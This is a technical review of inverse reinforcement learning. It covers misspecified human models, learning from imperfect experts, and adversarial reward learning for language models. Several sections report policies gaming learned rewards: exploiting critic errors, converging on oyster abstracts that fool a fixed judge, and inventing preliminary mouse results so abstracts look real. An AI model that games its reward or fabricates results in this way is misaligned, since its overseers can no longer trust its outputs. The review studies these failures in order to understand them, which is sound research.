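Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But for an optimal player, replacing the exact planner with a neural network lowered the score by about ten percentage points, and Shah and colleagues consider this loss larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The exact planner also did well for biased players without noise, scoring from 87.5 to 98.9. In these mazes, finding the square with the highest reward was often enough, and a biased player usually still reached it.

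The fifth row shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Without the optimal start, the learned planner and rewards gave the best predictions of how an optimal player would move in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. The predictions were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% with the optimal start, yet the learned rewards were almost useless. Predicting behaviour in a new environment is therefore a good test of a reward only if the behaviour model is fixed in advance.

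### Mistakes can reveal preferences

A known bias can make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, lowering the discount factor makes the person short-sighted, and raising the probability they assign to good outcomes makes them optimistic. The learner knows the exact bias and computes the probability of each of 64 possible rewards from the person's actions.

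With 30 recorded steps in small random environments, every bias except one had at least one setting that made reward inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational expert. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Mistakes can be informative because they can depend on what the expert wants. For example, a perfectly rational driver merges behind another car whether or not they like to go fast, because merging is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't like speed stays behind.

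The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the expert. When Chan and colleagues treated a biased person as just noisy, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias, even without its exact strength, was still better than assuming noise. In the corridor, a learner whose model included players' tendency to pause before taking a prize would not need to add a reward for square 4.

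### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the behaviour model still leave the learned reward accurate enough, assuming unlimited data. One standard is that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true reward in the training environment. A stricter standard is that it ranks all policies there in the same order as the true reward does.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the full ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
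|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | wrong β | any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | wrong weight on the bonus | no simple description |

A wrong β is harmless by this standard because it only changes the scale of the learned reward, but the standard covers only the training environment.

The result on best policies has the same limit. Suppose the corridor's player pauses less often, so that only 40% of the presses on square 4 are waits. With β = 50, a Boltzmann learner gives the square a reward of about 0.091. If the coin is on square 5, an agent with this reward takes it, as the theorem predicts. But if the coin is on square 6, the agent waits on square 4 forever, because waiting is worth 0.91 and walking on only 0.90.

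None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics under either standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in either can't be guaranteed to lead to a similar ranking, which they had presumed it would in 2022. On a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1, unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, and no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, however small the error.

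The proof for the discount factor uses potential shaping. Suppose a player can go to the exit directly or through a side room. Add 900 to the reward for entering the room and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, the two changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can include them without fitting the expert any worse. If the correct γ is 0.89, the same changes add 10 to the value of the detour, which could easily outweigh the other rewards.

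Wrong dynamics cause the same problem through S′-redistribution, because rewards for moving and slipping that cancel under the assumed dynamics no longer cancel under the real ones.

Small errors in the estimated policy can be just as damaging. Two reward functions can have almost the same values and still rank policies in opposite orders, for example if they share a large shaping term and differ only in the sign of a tiny preference. Noisy experts with these rewards behave almost identically, so a slight error in measuring their behaviour could reverse the learned preference.

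These are again worst-case results, and a limit on the size of rewards would exclude the numbers in the side-room example. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward could avoid some of the problems, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that, with continuous actions, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But constructing such a policy requires changing the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

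Under two further assumptions, they prove that the error shrinks as the model improves. If θ\* contains the true reward's parameters and θ̃ the learned ones, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving it halves the bound. The constant c measures how strongly the log-probabilities of actions curve as the reward's parameters change.

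One assumption is that this curvature never falls below c. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. The other assumption is that only one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. This second assumption rules out the ambiguity that allowed a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics to have a huge effect, so the two sets of results are compatible. A better model of the expert is therefore most useful once other information, such as an anchor or a second environment, has determined the rest of the reward.

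Even then, a small error in the parameters doesn't guarantee low regret. In the corridor, the learner's estimate for one square was off by only 0.1, and the agent still never collected the coin. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a new environment can amplify small differences between rewards, so they don't bound the loss in performance.

Their experiments used small grids and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the behaviour model did not lead to large errors in the learned reward, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. Chan and colleagues explain that such tests are hard to score on people because the experimenter doesn't know a person's true reward, and asking the person only helps if the experimenter already knows which biases affect the answer. For this reason, both Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues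 used simulated people.

### Learning without an optimal expert

A learner can also assume only a limit on how much return an expert's mistakes lose, without modelling the mistakes in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several imperfect experts. For each expert, the user specifies a number ε, and the learner keeps every reward under which that expert's return is within ε of the best possible. The feasible set contains the rewards that meet this condition for all the experts.

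In the corridor, the habit of pausing lowers the player's return by 0.081. With a declared limit of 0.1, and leaving out the paper's normalisation of rewards, the reward for square 4 could be anything from about −0.02 to 0.11. This range includes both the true value of 0 and the false value of 0.1. If the user underestimates the mistake and declares a limit of 0.05, the lowest possible reward is about 0.04, which excludes the true value of 0.

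Adding an expert can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that these rewards approach those that fit an optimal expert if some mixture of the experts' behaviour is close to optimal and the limits are small. They also give conditions under which the experts' different strengths rule out enough wrong rewards for this to work without any near-optimal expert. Unlike T-REX, the method needs no ranking, so it can learn from people who are equally good overall but have different strengths.

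A test used 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version, the first expert knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each expert knew a different portal and no others. The user-declared limit was always 0.1. The next table gives the gap, ideally 0, between the return of the truly optimal policy and the highest possible return, both measured by the learned reward.

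| Experts | Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved when each expert knew only one portal, because it rewards what the experts do most often. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 experts didn't know the shortcut. The feasible-set method combined what each expert knew.

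The gap is an incomplete measure because a constant reward would also have a gap of 0. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the experts over a baseline policy known to be worse. The method therefore relies on both that comparison and the declared limits.

In another test, a small language model learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of five experts knew how to use one tool and made errors with the others. The model scored the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

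Users rarely know how far an expert is from optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires some other way to recognise good performance, which may be hard to find when people turned to demonstrations because they couldn't write down a reward.

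## Learning rewards for language models from expert examples

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply IRL, researchers treat the question and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The demonstrations are answers from an expert, often a stronger language model, and sometimes include the reasoning behind those answers. Behavioural cloning on this data is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

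Choosing a token just adds it to the text, whatever the question, so nothing like the swapped buttons can happen. Potential shaping also becomes harmless if the action is the whole answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, consider a model that maximises a reward r but pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its original answer probabilities π₀. For a question q and an answer a, its best policy is

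π(a | q) = π₀(a | q) exp(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(q, a) = β log [π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)] + β log Z(q).

The last term would be unknown even if the expert's policy were known perfectly, but it is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect which answer is best.

A data set usually contains one expert answer per question, but the reward has to score all the answers the expert didn't write, which is harder. It may also have to score answers to new questions, on new subjects or from a different model.

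### Style is easier to detect than quality

Suppose the expert's solutions to some arithmetic problems are about 60 words long and the model's are about 200. A discriminator can classify nearly every solution correctly by counting words, and training on its reward teaches the model to write shorter solutions rather than correct ones. A game-playing agent couldn't change the levels that distinguished it from the expert, but a language model can shorten its answers. Once it does, the discriminator has to rely on another difference, which may be just as superficial.

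Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their method, reasoning AIRL, to avoid this. They call the discriminator a critic. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each question.
2. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions with the same final answer as the expert's. The negative examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted, such as a flipped sign or a changed number.
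3. The critic learns to estimate the probability D that a solution is a positive example, based on the text up to a given token.
4. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), averaged over the solution. Solutions that score above the average of their group of eight become more likely.

Both sets contain text by the expert and text by the policy, so style alone can't separate them. In a test with a small model on school maths problems, the policy's accuracy was 31% when the critic learned only to tell expert text from policy text, and 56% when the text was sorted into the sets by final answer. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Inserting errors raised that correlation to 0.54 and lowered the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but hardly changed the policy's accuracy.

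The method compares final answers with the expert's, which is much the same check that an automatic marker would make on these problems, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as learning from demonstrations alone. This check would not work for essays, which have no final answer. Unlike AIRL's discriminator, the critic also leaves out the policy's own probabilities, so its ideal output is closer to the log-odds that a solution is right than to the expert's advantage.

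They trained three models on three data sets: GSM8K (school maths with human solutions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). Language models wrote the demonstrations for the last two. One version of the critic scored only the last token, another every 15th token and a third every token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on held-out questions, with a margin of error of about two points. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with an automatic marker.

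| Data and model | SFT | Last token | Every 15th | Every token | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
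| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The last-token version did better than SFT in seven of the nine cases, but the gains were large only on GSM8K. Scoring more tokens made training less stable. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, which means the policy was exploiting errors in the critic.

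### Reusing the critic on new questions

After training, Fanconi and colleagues froze the critic and used it to choose among 16 solutions to each held-out question. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of model, data and version. The biggest gain, 17.4 points, came from the critic whose policy had fallen to 38.4%, so even that critic contained useful information about correctness. Critics trained on one data set also improved the choice of answers on another, by up to 13 points.

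But taking the most common final answer among the 16 is much simpler, needs no reward, and often did better. On GSM8K it added 15.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, while the three critics added between 8.3 and 11.3. Weighting each answer's vote by its reward added as much as 16.4 points.

They also tested whether the critic could locate a mistake. They took correct GSM8K solutions, put one error in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the every-token critics, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, compared with about 32% by chance. The critics had seen the same kinds of errors in training, so this is little evidence of how well they would locate other kinds.

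Fanconi and colleagues did not train a new policy on the frozen critic, which would be a harder test than choosing among 16 solutions.

### A critic that compares two answers

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses one language model as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then names one as the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles:

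| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

In the maths tasks, a critic that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p by naming an answer, so it does best to declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55. Without ties, a policy that had caught up with the expert would receive a reward of 0 or 1 at random, which would make training noisy. The critic declared a tie about 70% of the time after the first 150 training steps.

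Cai and colleagues used three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and the expert solutions came from GPT-5. DeepMath has about 103,000 general maths problems, and they used only the final answers. The third task was writing a poem from a short prompt, with about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

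| Task and model size | Original model | SFT | RARO | Automatic marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none |

On DeepMath, the best competing method without a marker rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. It reached 49.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model.

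The maths results are weaker evidence for reward learning than the poetry results. During training, the critic always receives the expert's answer. If that answer is a single number, the critic can do most of the grading by declaring a tie when the two answers match. The critic is also instructed to say which answer is correct, so it doesn't have to learn from the demonstrations that correctness matters.

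The critic was useful even without the expert's answer. At test time, Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among several of the policy's answers, with the critic choosing the winner of each match. With 16 answers, the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. On Countdown, a tournament raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. The win rate for the 7B model's poems stayed at 25.0%, so the critic helped little on the one task that has no marker to grade answers. As with reasoning AIRL, nobody trained a new policy on the finished critic.

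### How policies exploit a critic

Cai and colleagues removed the parts of RARO one at a time on DeepMath, with the 1.5B model. The full method scored 41.3%.

| Part removed | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Store of past answers | 35.4% | The policy cycled through tricks that fooled the critic |
| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| Comparison of two answers | 36.9% | The policy's reward became very noisy |
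| Tie option | 38.6% | |
| Shared model for both roles | 39.4% | |

The first row shows the language-model version of discriminator forgetting. When the critic trained without past answers, its rewards swung wildly after about 300 steps, and eventually it output a tie for every comparison. The full method avoids this by drawing half of the critic's training pairs from the store of past answers. Rewards on the poetry task still oscillated, and Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. It is therefore unclear which version of the critic to save as the reward.

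### Learning from reference answers alone

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use a simpler critic, called a judge, in their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The judge is a separate language model that takes a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer came from the reference set. This probability is the policy's reward. The judge and the policy train in parallel, but the judge skips updates while its accuracy is above a set threshold, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

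Three of the tasks have exact answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, a version of Countdown in which the model edits a Python file, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The next table gives scores out of 100 on held-out problems. The smaller judge was the same size as the policy.

| Task | SFT | Automatic marker | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
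|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| Countdown in Python | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Chemical formula | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

With a large enough judge, RAL did at least as well as the marker. One possible reason is that a marker gives the same reward to every wrong answer, so the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. The judge tended to give higher scores to answers closer to correct. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the marker baselines, and RAL's lead on the first two tasks is within the margin of error. On the chemistry task, plain copying did better than every form of reinforcement learning.

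As in RARO, the judge didn't have to infer the whole goal from examples. Its instructions for Countdown list the rules of a valid solution, and those for multiplication describe the reference answers as exact products. The results show that a judge can learn to apply such a rule well enough to train a policy without anyone marking the policy's answers.

A fourth task is a better test of inference from examples. The policy's only instruction was to write a plausible research-paper abstract. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical, but neither the policy's instructions nor the judge's mentioned this. By the end of training, nearly all of the policy's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start. The judge had therefore inferred the subject from the references, though a subject is much easier to detect than scientific quality.

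### Fixed and moving judges

Bou and colleagues repeated the abstract task with a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose instructions described the real abstracts as biomedical. The judge compared each generated abstract with a real one. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is ecology, not medicine. The policy had converged on one kind of abstract that the judge usually mistook for a real one.

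Training the judge alongside the policy prevented this, presumably because a judge trained on hundreds of oyster abstracts soon learns to recognise them as the policy's. However, the two judges also differed in other ways. Haiku had never been trained on the reference abstracts, and it gave a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a probability. A fairer test of freezing would be to freeze a judge that RAL had already trained and train a new policy against it.

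The last task suggests why such a judge might fail. The policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone, and a 235-billion-parameter model judged them. The judge's accuracy on the latest abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the policy found new ways to fool it and the judge learned to spot them. Its accuracy on older abstracts stayed high, thanks to a store of past answers. At any given moment, the reward was probably too high for something the policy had not yet exploited. Updating the judge corrects such errors as they appear, but a frozen judge would keep any that remained when the updates stopped.

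The resulting policy imitated real abstracts well. Biomedical PhD holders and students saw a real abstract and a generated one, and had to say which was generated. They were wrong 55% of the time for RAL, 44% for the same model before training, and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models given the same task were wrong about 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% for the other systems.

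An abstract can look real without being true. Given only a title about a nanomedicine for kidney injury, the policy invented preliminary studies and wrote that they had already worked in mice. Real proposals often report preliminary results, so the reward favours abstracts that include them, even if they are invented. The reward is underfitted in this respect, because a judge that sees only a title and an abstract can't check whether the studies took place. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

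### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward itself. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), the reward is a short Python program that takes a state and returns a number. The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads some expert and random trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. An evolutionary search improves them. The language model sees a program along with states that it scored badly, and writes a corrected version. The search keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the others, as measured by AIRL's loss.
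3. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new negative examples for another round.

Sapora and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The search skipped the third stage and used eight expert trajectories per task, compared with 2,000 for GAIL. They then trained new agents on the finished programs, a retraining test that the three text-based methods lack. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks.

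| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for all tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

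Agents trained on GRACE's rewards sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because GRACE's programs also reward progress, while the true reward comes only at the end of the task. The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks, because GAIL's discriminator was given images, while GRACE's programs were given a grid that lists each object's type and colour.

Sapora and colleagues invented the three tasks marked "new" so that the language model couldn't have seen them before. In two of these, agents hardly learned even with the true reward, so the tasks are weak tests of the learned one. In the third, GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward, even though its programs had separated held-out expert and random trajectories perfectly. A program can pass that easy test while missing part of the goal. Some programs for "open two doors" didn't check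 the order of the doors, and some for sorting didn't check where the agent dropped the objects.

They also learned rewards for three tasks in an Android phone's clock app, using 8 to 12 human demonstrations per task, and trained agents on these rewards in the AndroidWorld simulator. They report success only as a learning curve averaged over the three tasks, so it is hard to tell how well each reward worked.

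### What readable code offers on an unseen task

The reward program for setting a timer extracts the requested time from the instruction and compares it with the digits on the screen. It gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for matching leading digits, and 100 for an exact match. Because it uses the requested time, it should work for durations that nobody demonstrated, whereas a neural network trained on a dozen examples might not.

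A reader can also find mistakes in the program before training an agent. It gives full marks once the digits are right, even if the agent never starts the timer. It recognises only times written in digits, and if it finds none, it assumes one minute. If someone asks for "half an hour", an agent trained on this reward would learn to set a timer for one minute. Such errors would be harder to see and fix in a neural network's weights.

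The demonstrations remain ambiguous even when the reward is readable code. Many programs fit eight trajectories, and the choice among them depends largely on the language model's prior knowledge of balls, doors and timers. This knowledge helps when a task has its usual meaning, but it could lead to the wrong reward when an expert has unusual preferences. Sapora and colleagues add that a small change to the environment can break an assumption in the code and make the reward useless, and that code is poorly suited to goals that depend on images, such as finding a cat. Their single reward for many BabyAI tasks reused parts of its code across tasks, but its demonstrations covered every task in the test, so it is still unknown whether those parts would produce a correct reward for a task without demonstrations.
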